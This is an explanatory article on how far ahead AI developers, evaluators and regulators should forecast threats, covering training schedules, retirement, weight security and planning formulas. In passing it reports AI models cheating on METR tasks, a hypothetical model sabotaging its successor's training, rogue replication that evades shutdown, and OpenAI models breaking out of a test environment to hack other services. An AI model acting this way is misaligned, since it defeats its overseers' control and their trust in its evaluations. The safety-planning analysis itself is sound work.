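# How far ahead to forecast threats when developing, deploying and regulating AI systems

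## What a forecast horizon is and why one AI system needs several

Companies that build advanced AI models assess a model's dangers before releasing it, and some start during training. They ask who might steal or sabotage the model, what a malicious user could do with it, and whether it could end up acting in ways that nobody can stop. Every answer is partly a forecast, because training a large model takes weeks or months, customers use it after that, and attackers and rival companies keep working throughout. The conditions assessed when training starts will have changed by the time the model is released, and again by the time the company retires it.

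AI capabilities can change a lot in a year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reported that AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. Anyone who had planned around ten minutes would have been off by a factor of three within a year.

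### Horizon, coverage period, lead time, reliable range

A forecast horizon is how far into the future a forecast extends, counted from a stated starting date. The term comes from business forecasting. In the Institute of Business Forecasting's glossary entry *Forecast Horizon*, a forecast prepared two months ahead has a horizon of two months. People tend to leave out the starting date. Statisticians count from the forecast origin, which forvis' *Glossary* defines as the most recent period whose data went into the model. That period can be well before the forecast is published.

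In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. The assessment had a six-month horizon and gave a worst-case figure for April 2026, but six months from publication runs to mid-May.

A threat assessment has to cover the whole time during which someone can attack or misuse a system, or the system can cause harm. This coverage period begins before release, because the dangers METR studies can arise while a model is used only inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly extends risk assessment to some internal uses. The period ends when the last usable copy is gone, which may never happen for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

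Lead time is the time between deciding on something, such as a training run, a safeguard or a law, and having it in effect. (Economists also use the term for the gap between a leading indicator and what it predicts, such as between building permits and housing construction, the example in SMU's course notes *Some Definitions*.) Supply-chain planners start from lead times when they choose a horizon. Manning's *How long should the forecasting horizon be?*, a handbook chapter for demand planners, advises asking what the supply chain is trying to achieve and how long the decisions involved take to produce results.

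The reliable range is how far ahead forecasts of a given kind have proved better than simple guesses, such as that next year will look like this one. It depends on the forecasts' track record, not on the forecaster's confidence. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, noted that businesses extrapolate past trends up to two years ahead for operational planning, and much further only in some situations, such as population forecasts. This practice is only weak evidence that such forecasts are accurate. There is even less evidence for AI forecasts. When METR made its six-month projection, it had been projecting its trend forward for about eight months.

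The coverage period, forecast horizon and reliable range can all differ. Suppose a developer expects its next model to need protection for 36 months, from the first day of training until the last server shuts down. That is the coverage period. Its security team writes a threat forecast with a horizon of 24 months, but past forecasts of this kind have beaten simple guesses for only 12 months, which is the reliable range. The developer can therefore rely on the forecast for the first year, should trust it much less for the second, even though it looks just the same, and has no forecast for the third. Extending the forecast to 36 months would lengthen the horizon but not the reliable range.

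The limited range of reliable forecasts becomes a problem when protections take a long time to build. Suppose a developer can forecast threats reliably 12 months ahead, and it will need more secure storage for the model in month 18. If the storage takes 18 months to build, the developer has to order it on day one, based on a guess about a date six months beyond its reliable range. If it waits until month 18 is within that range, it orders in month 6 and gets the storage in month 24, which leaves the model exposed for six months to a threat the developer had correctly forecast. If the reliable range had covered the whole coverage period, one careful forecast at the start could have served for every decision.

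### Threats to a system and threats from it

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a neural network and so determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so theft of the weights is an obvious threat *to* the system. An attacker can also interfere earlier, by planting corrupted examples in the training data (data poisoning) or by hiding code that later gives an outsider control. Attacks on a model in use include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its safeguards.

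Threats *from* a system include people misusing it for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development, and the system escaping human control. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered two possible steps towards loss of control. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a very rapid rise in capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which a system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between threats to and from a system when they separate security (a system's resilience to interference and leaks) from safety (its being unlikely to cause harm).

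The distinction matters for planning because these threats arise at different times. Model weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made them useful, whereas the public mostly can't misuse a model until it is released. The defences also have different lead times, since a secure data centre takes much longer to build than a chatbot filter. A single forecast horizon will therefore be too short for some of these decisions and needlessly long for others.

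Still, one kind of threat can turn into the other. A thief who copies the weights gets a model without the developer's monitoring and will not retire it on the developer's schedule. The developer then no longer controls when the coverage period ends, just as if it had published the weights.

This can change after the model is finished, even if its weights stay the same, because three things around the weights change.

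Attackers get better over time, partly by using AI. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Other improvements don't require AI. For example, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get it past a model's safety training.

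The tools around the model also improve. Developers add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, remember and use other programs. Using its own scaffold, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated task length was under one hour. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks were slightly different, but the model's weights were the same. If changing the scaffold can make that much difference, a test on release day cannot show what the same model will be able to do with the next year's scaffolds.

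To forecast the threats around its own model, a company also needs some view of what everyone else will release. Rival models lower a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses, since a fraudster with ten other assistants to choose from gains little from an eleventh. But a stronger rival model may also help someone break into the company's older one. Abilities can spread even from models whose weights stay secret, through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

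### Measuring how dangerous a model is

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes it attractive to people who write rules. Effective compute adjusts this figure for improvements in algorithms, so that training runs from different years can be compared. If a new method reaches the same result with half the calculation, a run of the same size counts double. Neither figure includes the compute a model uses while answering. Bengio and colleagues caution that developers now also gain capability by using more compute at that stage, which a threshold on training compute misses.

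Evaluations are systematic tests, run before or after release, of what a model can do, how it fails and what effects it might have. Developers compare the results with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for specified safeguards once a model reaches them. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that under the EU's code of practice for AI developers these tiers must be measurable and fixed in advance, so that a company cannot loosen its standards just before a release decision.

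OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how tiers lead to different horizons. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. A forecast about "High" has to reach the planned release date. A forecast about "Critical" is needed sooner, because a model could reach that threshold halfway through training, when the safeguards would already have to be in place.

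Test results are uncertain and models keep improving between tests, so a careful developer leaves a safety margin between measured capability and the level it treats as dangerous. It also needs trigger points, which are events, dates or amounts of training compute at which it must make a new assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the policy of one developer that reassesses its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. The review criticizes the policy for giving too little detail on what "performance" means. This criticism is fair, because a developer can't act on a trigger it can't measure. Slippage is the delay of a planned date, whether for a model, a safeguard or a rule. A release that slips by three months relies on a forecast that is three months older.

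### "Time horizon" usually means something else

In AI research the phrase "time horizon" most often refers to the length of a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agents' success rates:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

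Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero, so $h$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, called its 50% task time horizon. The horizon measures capability in hours of human work. It is not the time an agent can run unattended, a common misreading that METR corrects in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

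A single document can use "horizon" in both senses. METR's forecast horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was six months. The model's task time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst case for April 2026 was a task time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. The two senses are easier to confuse in Kwa and colleagues' work, where both horizons are measured in months or years. They extrapolated their trend and estimated that sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, AI will handle tasks that take a person a month. The task time horizon in that estimate is one month, and the forecast horizon is three to six years.

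Task time horizons often feed into threat forecasts, so their uncertainty matters too. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. By May, METR was marking all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

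### Who sets the horizon

Developers use forecasts to decide whether to begin a training run, which safeguards to have ready, and when to release. They choose most of the dates of these decisions, and they know better than outsiders what they plan to build next.

Outside evaluators such as METR decide how long their findings remain valid. METR concluded that further development beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk from the two threats it studied. That conclusion applied only to OpenAI's models, for six months, and only if existing trends continued, so it needs renewing. METR said that it could not rule out a breakthrough, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified. It went on to examine AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the assessment window for that exercise,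 meaning the period the evaluators looked at, as 16 February to 16 March. METR ran another exercise from August to October. Any forecast the evaluators make from such an exercise extends beyond the end of its assessment window.

Regulators decide when a developer has to reassess a model's risks. Companies that sign the EU code commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle, so a single test before release is not enough to comply.

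Forecasting is hardest for legislators because their lead times are so long. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. A legislator who writes a training-compute threshold into a bill has to judge which models it will cover when the law takes effect, and those models may be several generations newer than the ones in use during drafting.

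## Establishing the dates of training, release and retirement

How far ahead a forecast needs to look depends on the developer's schedule, so the first step is to establish that schedule. It has seven dates: the decision to train the model, the start of training, the end of training, the first use inside the company, the release to customers, the end of service, and the deletion of the last copy of the weights. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend planning around such phases and listing safety and security tasks for each one. They also caution that this approach leaves out what other people are doing. The dates show when attackers and misusers can get at a model, but not how capable they will be by then.

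The running example is an invented model. Its developer already owns the chips it needs, so training starts in the month of the decision.

| Event | Date | Months after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to train; training starts | January 2027 | 0 |
| Training ends; staff start using the model | July 2027 | 6 |
| Release | October 2027 | 9 |
| End of service | October 2029 | 33 |
| Deletion of the weights | October 2031 | 57 |

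Most of these intervals resemble what large developers did in 2025 and 2026. The last one is tidier than real practice.

### From the decision to the first day of training

If the company did not already have its chips, the first row would have to start much earlier. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the AI research nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates the wait for different sizes of investment. A lab spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A new data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large site or power plant takes two to three. A $300 billion investment would probably require new chip factories, which take four to five years. As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Companies in a hurry can beat these estimates, as xAI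 did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Newer estimates of construction time vary a lot. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of at least one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, were due to come online in 2026, and that xAI aimed to bring one of them to that size in 12 months. But GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch tracks. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, estimates that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the national average wait for power is four years.

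The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun. By then the company has already chosen the site and may have spent a long time arranging power, so the lead time from the decision to build is longer than Epoch's figures.

When forecasting threats, it helps to record when a developer commits money to a site as well as when it decides how to use the chips. In the example, the developer made the second decision in January 2027. If it had needed a new site that took two years to build, it would have committed the money by January 2025. That earlier decision would have roughly determined how large a model it could train, and so roughly how dangerous a model it needed to prepare for. Outsiders can't see the decision about the chips, but they can often see the site being built,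 because a site of this size is hard to hide.

### Why training runs have a best length

More training generally makes a better model, which might seem to be a reason to train for years. But chips and training methods keep improving, and a run that has already started gets little benefit from them. Suppose a company has to finish a run on a set date, $D$ years from now, and that it buys its chips and settles its method on the day the run starts. Usable technology, meaning the amount of useful training a dollar buys per day, grows at a continuous rate $g$. A run lasting $T$ years starts at $D-T$, when the technology is better by a factor of $e^{g(D-T)}$, and then uses that technology for $T$ years. The total compute is

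$$C(T) \propto T\,e^{g(D-T)}$$

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dC}{dT} \propto (1-gT)\,e^{g(D-T)}$$

which is positive when $T$ is below $1/g$ and negative when it is above. The company therefore gets the most compute from a run of length $T = 1/g$, whatever the finishing date. Put another way, starting slightly earlier lengthens the run in proportion to $1/T$, but it also makes the whole run less productive, in proportion to $g$. Once $1/T$ has fallen to $g$, starting any earlier is a loss.

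If usable technology triples every year, $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the best length is about 11 months. If it grows tenfold every year, $g = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and the best length is about 5 months.

A training run that misses the best length by a few months yields only a little less compute. With yearly tripling, six-month and 18-month runs each yield 86% as much compute as the best run, while a three-month run yields 57%. By training for six months, the developer in the example gives up about a seventh of the compute it could have had but gets five more months before it has to commit itself.

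In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. They also accounted for growing training budgets and improving algorithms, since a company that delays training benefits from those too.

| What improves while the company waits | Growth rate $g$ per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
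| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

These results assume that the company can't add chips during a run. If it can, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, because new money can buy new chips while training continues. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because the company largely commits to a method at the start. In May 2026 Epoch added a case with all three kinds of growth in which the company can add chips partway through, and the best run length was 10.2 months.

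In a 2025 update, Epoch AI left budgets out for the same reason and used newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Together these give about fourfold growth a year, so $g \approx 1.40$ and the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, where plausible growth ranges from twofold to sixfold. Epoch also found, in a sample of 38 large language models, that frontier training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. A six-month training run is therefore, if anything, short for a frontier model released in late 2027.

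It is easy to dispute the model's assumptions that progress is smooth, the deadline is fixed and the company buys its own chips. A company that rents a small share of a large pool of chips would do better to wait until close to the deadline and then train very briefly on very many chips. Sevilla and colleagues think their figures are probably too high, because uncertainty about progress makes long commitments less attractive and large runs break down.

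*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the calculation on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out the tightest limit the post considered, 5.4 months, but was consistent with the rest. However, the developers had not been making the trade-off the model describes. Their chips were on average two and a half years out of date, and longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones. New chips appear only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Epoch conceded in a reply that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly.

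So the calculation is more useful as an upper limit than as a prediction. A developer sets its own model's schedule and hardly needs the calculation for that, but it doesn't know its rivals' schedules. A rival that starts training in February 2027 and trains for eight months will finish in October, the month the example's model is released. A forecast written in January therefore has to allow for competing models whose training has not begun.

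### Internal use before release

Employees usually get to use a model well before customers do, though *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. For GPT-5, the only published interval is the three weeks that outside testers had the model, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The three months in the example are well within this range.

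A model can already do harm while in internal use because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, internal models and the people using them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights. A misbehaving model could sabotage the training of its successor. A malicious employee could use a version without safety filters, which companies make for testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may also run internal systems with fewer safeguards in general, but calls this speculative because outsiders know so little about those systems. The case is weaker for theft by outside hackers, since Delaney and colleagues think that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale.

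Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows that a threat assessment has to be ready before wide internal use. After seeing signs during training that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review before wide internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic still found problems in its safety processes once staff were using the model. A threat assessment that was ready only for the April announcement would have missed the first six weeks of internal use.

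Harm can also occur during testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

The date of first internal use can be hard to pin down. Anthropic's staff began using an early version before the model was finished. The example gives internal use and the model's completion the same date only to keep the arithmetic simple. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, developers are expected to review their safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurred that working systems can escape the rules. The safest date for a threat schedule is the earliest one on which the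 model can act on anything outside its test environment, whatever the company calls that stage.

Some models may never be released publicly. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of doing AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Twenty people are too few to support a forecast, but Anthropic has already limited access to one model, offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work. A developer that expects not to release a model publicly should leave the release date blank and still start the coverage period.

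### How long models stay in service

Developers publish retirement dates mainly so that customers can move their software to newer models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. The table counts months of service from the date in each model's name, which can differ slightly from the release date.

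| Model | Date in name | End of service | Months in service | Months of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (first listed version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 | 3 |

The 24 months in the example is long for a Claude model but not for an OpenAI model. A threat plan should assume a service life towards the long end of the range, because some preparation goes unused if a model retires early, but if it stays in service longer than planned, customers will still be using it and attackers targeting it without a current threat assessment.

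Anthropic gives each active model a date before which it will not retire it, usually a year after release, but the model can stay in service longer. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the date was 15 October 2026, and in early December the model was still active with no retirement announced. Notice periods can also be shorter than the developer's policy states. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six. When the example's developer writes "October 2029" in January 2027, it is making an assumption about a date 33 months ahead, and it may not announce the real date until a few months before service ends.

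The retirement date to record is the one on which the last customer loses access, because a single date does not always cover every customer. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request.

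### Deleting the weights, and copies nobody can delete

When service actually ends, people can no longer jailbreak or misuse the model through the company's own products, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as they exist. For this reason, the example has a separate deletion date two years later, and the EU code requires developers to keep securing weights until they delete or publish them.

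Some developers plan to keep their models' weights indefinitely. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every later model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, for reasons that include research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. However, the policy gives the company more and more files to protect. Under such a policy, the last row of the example would have no date. A company that does delete its weights must also account for backups and any copies held by cloud partners before it can consider the deletion complete.

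An open-weight model has no deletion date to record. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a company can do if a hosted model turns out to be dangerous: block particular users, limit how often people can use it, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down and even destroy it. The paper describes these restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models.

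A model with published weights has no end date, even once it is obsolete. Its marginal risk does fall as newer models appear, and the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. But the downloaded copies can still do everything they could do on release day, and more as scaffolding improves, which O'Brien and colleagues warn can happen faster than anyone builds a new model. Suppose the developer in the example published its weights in October 2027. If someone found a dangerous new use for them in 2030, the developer could warn people but could not withdraw the model. Before October 2027, it would have to foresee any danger in the downloaded copies that it wanted to prevent.

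## Calculating how far ahead the assessment must look

A developer can turn its schedule into a forecast horizon by addition. Counting in months from the day it writes the assessment, the coverage period ends after

$$H = R + S + C + P$$

where $R$ is the time until release, $S$ is the service life, $C$ is how long surviving or stolen copies stay dangerous after service ends, and $P$ is the time an attacker needs to prepare. The months before release count too, because the forecast has to reach past them.

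If staff use the model before release, $R$ should end at first internal use and $S$ should include the internal use. In the running example, six months to first internal use plus 27 months of internal and public use gives 33 months, the same total as nine months to release plus 24 months of public service. It is easy to add six to 24 by mistake, which gives 30 months and omits the last three months of service.

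The value of $C$ differs by threat. For misuse through the developer's own products, $C$ is zero, because that misuse ends when the service does. For theft, $C$ lasts until the developer deletes the weights, which is 24 months in the example and brings the total to 57 months. A copy stolen the day before deletion would remain dangerous until other models made it redundant. The developer can only guess how long that would take, and the example assumes another 24 months.

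Preparation time, $P$, comes at the end of the sum because harm can occur long after the model helps someone cause it. Someone who uses the model in its last week of service to plan an attack may not carry it out until the following summer. For the theft itself, $P$ is zero because a thief must finish preparing before the developer deletes the weights.

### How long attackers prepare

There is little data on this, and none of it concerns people misusing AI. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, borrows figures from a study of US terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016. Of the 1,360 cases, 272 had usable information about timing. A quarter of the plots took up to 20 days to plan, a quarter took 21 to 95 days, a quarter took 96 to 285 days, and the rest took longer. About 5% took less than a day,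 and 98% were over within three years. (Zhang also gives the interquartile range as 20 to 95 days, but on these quartiles the middle half of the plots would run from 20 to 285 days.)

These figures leave out four-fifths of the cases, which may have been quicker or slower. Zhang treats the numbers as a rough proxy and expects AI to shorten preparation. The proposed scale for classifying attackers therefore has separate levels for plans that take less than a day and less than a week.

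For cyberattacks, Zhang uses a 2026 report by the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. This figure measures time after the preparation is over, so it shouldn't go into the formula as $P$. It is still useful for thinking about theft. About 39% of the intrusions lasted more than a month and about 12% lasted more than six months, so an intruder could enter the developer's network during training and wait for the finished weights. A developer that first looks for intruders on the day training ends may be too late.

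If the developer sets $P$ to the median, about three months, the assessment will leave out half of the plots. The upper quartile, about nine months, leaves out a quarter, and three years leaves out only 2%. The slow plots probably matter out of proportion to their number because, as Zhang points out, patient attackers can learn from failed attempts and wait for good conditions. The example uses nine months as a compromise.

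| Threat | $R$ | $S$ | $C$ | $P$ | Total months | Coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the developer's service | 9 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 42 | July 2030 |
| Theft of the developer's copies | 9 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 57 | October 2031 |
| Misuse of a copy stolen just before deletion | 9 | 24 | 48 | 9 | 90 | July 2034 |

With three years of preparation instead of nine months, the first row would end in October 2032.

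Nobody can forecast AI threats seven and a half years ahead in any detail, and the reliable range in the earlier example was only 12 months. The total is still worth calculating because it shows the developer how much of the period it is responsible for lies beyond what it can forecast well. If the total is too long, the developer can also shorten it. For example, deleting the weights when service ends would take 24 months off the last two rows.

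### When to start building a safeguard

The coverage period gives the furthest date the assessment must reach. A developer also needs to know which threats to act on now. Let $T$ be the expected time until a threat arrives, $L$ the lead time of the safeguard against it, and $D$ the time the company takes to make up its mind. The developer must start once

$$T \le L + D$$

When the two sides are equal, a safeguard started today will be ready on the day the threat arrives. When $T$ is smaller, the safeguard will be ready too late. Companies tend to forget $D$, although getting a budget approved can easily take a few months.

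If $T$ is the median of the developer's forecast, a developer who waits until the two sides are equal has about an even chance of being late, which is one reason to add a safety margin. But starting every safeguard early would be expensive, and some of the threats will never arrive. Long projects usually allow a cheaper first step, such as finishing the design or reserving the site. The developer can take that step on time and still cancel the rest.

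Protection for model weights shows how much lead times can differ. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND define five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states' hackers, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

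The lower levels rely largely on ordinary corporate security, which a company can buy and install fairly quickly. For the highest level, RAND's proposals include completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave the building, and special hardware that holds the weights while letting people query the model. A company can't add these in the month before release, because isolation affects the layout of a data centre and someone must first develop the hardware.

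The table applies the starting rule to the running example. The lead times are invented, and a real developer would have to get them from its engineers and suppliers.

| Safeguard | Needed by | Decision time plus lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for harmful requests | October 2027 | 1 + 3 months | June 2027 |
| Stricter staff access to the weights | July 2027 | 1 + 5 months | January 2027 |
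| Isolated data centre | July 2027 | 3 + 18 months | October 2025 |
| Purpose-built security hardware | July 2027 | 3 + 36 months | April 2024 |

By January 2027, when the developer decides to train, it is too late to order the data centre or the hardware. The January threat assessment can still lead to a filter and stricter access, but level 5 security can't be ready by July, however accurate the assessment is. The developer would have had to consider the strongest attackers when it planned the site, before it knew much about the model that would run there. The table also slightly overstates the time available, because partly trained weights may be worth stealing before July.

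### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a similar problem with quantum computers. Much of the encryption in use today relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations must switch to new methods before such machines exist, and sooner still if their information has to stay secret for a long time. In the inequality that carries Mosca's name, an organization is in trouble if

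$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is how long the information must stay secret, $y$ is how long the switch takes, and $z$ is the time until someone can break the present code.

The sum includes $x$ because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption will take three years, and the current code will hold for 12. A record sent just before the switch is complete must stay secret until year 13, but anyone who kept a copy can read it in year 12, so the hospital should have started switching a year ago. Encryption Consulting, a company that sells help with such switches, puts the more aggressive forecasts for a code-breaking quantum computer at around 2030. It also points out that $y$ is the only one of the three quantities an organization controls.

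For model weights, $x$ is how long the weights must be kept from other people, $y$ is how long it takes to install better protection, and $z$ is how long until attackers can defeat the present protection. Suppose that in July 2027, when training ends, the developer expects its present protection to hold for another 30 months. Better protection takes 21 months to decide on and build, and the weights must stay safe for the 51 months until they are deleted. Mosca's inequality gives 51 + 21 = 72, far more than 30, so the developer is already very late. Under the starting rule, which compares 21 with 30, the developer has nine months to spare.

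The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about what an attacker can take today. If a thief can copy an encrypted backup of the weights now and break the encryption later, Mosca's inequality applies in full, and moving the original to a better building doesn't protect the copy. If the thief can't get any copy yet, the old protection stops mattering once the developer has moved the weights and erased the old copies, so $x$ drops out and the starting rule is enough. The developer should use Mosca's inequality for encrypted copies that outsiders may already have or could easily get. Using it for every kind of theft would make the developer rush projects that could wait.

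The analogy is also weak for the other two quantities. A hospital can usually look up how long it must keep a patient's records secret, whereas the danger from stolen weights depends on what rivals release and how much scaffolding improves. Weights also have no single $z$, because it depends on the attacker. A quantum computer would break the same codes for every organization that still used them, but security that will keep out a criminal gang for years may already be too weak against a state. RAND's levels are useful here because a developer using them must name the attacker before estimating the date. Against the strongest attackers $z$ may already be zero, in which case the developer gains nothing by calculating how long to wait.

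### How the US military dates its threats

Weapons take years to design and then stay in service for decades, so a weapon designed against today's enemy may be obsolete by the time the first unit receives it. The US military therefore sets the date for which its analysts must assess the threat. The main document is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes as the authoritative threat assessment for a specific programme. The programme's managers, intelligence analysts and testers first agree which threats matter to the weapon. The analysts then assemble the report from standard threat descriptions and explain why each is relevant.

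*Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, a page on the military procurement reference site AcqNotes, says that a VOLT report compares a programme's needs with the likely threat at initial operational capability, roughly when the first units can use the weapon. But the Department of Defense's instruction *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires test plans, comparisons of alternative designs and other procurement documents to focus on the projected threat at least ten years after initial operational capability. The Air Force was still implementing this instruction in February 2025.

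The ten-year period predates the VOLT report. The VOLT report's predecessor was the System Threat Assessment Report, according to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*. For a weapon in development, a 2007 U.S. Army regulation required these reports to cover the period from initial operational capability to at least ten years later. For weapons already in service, each update covered the current year and the next ten. If one report covered several weapons, the period ran from when the first entered service to at least ten years after the last did. An AI developer could use the same rule for a family of models released over a year or two.

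Under the 2007 regulation, analysts normally updated the report every two years, or sooner if the threat changed significantly. Newer rules add closer monitoring between reports. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) tells intelligence centres to monitor particular thresholds continuously, as far as resources allow, and to review them periodically. If possible, the centres should also warn a programme before an adversary crosses a threshold.

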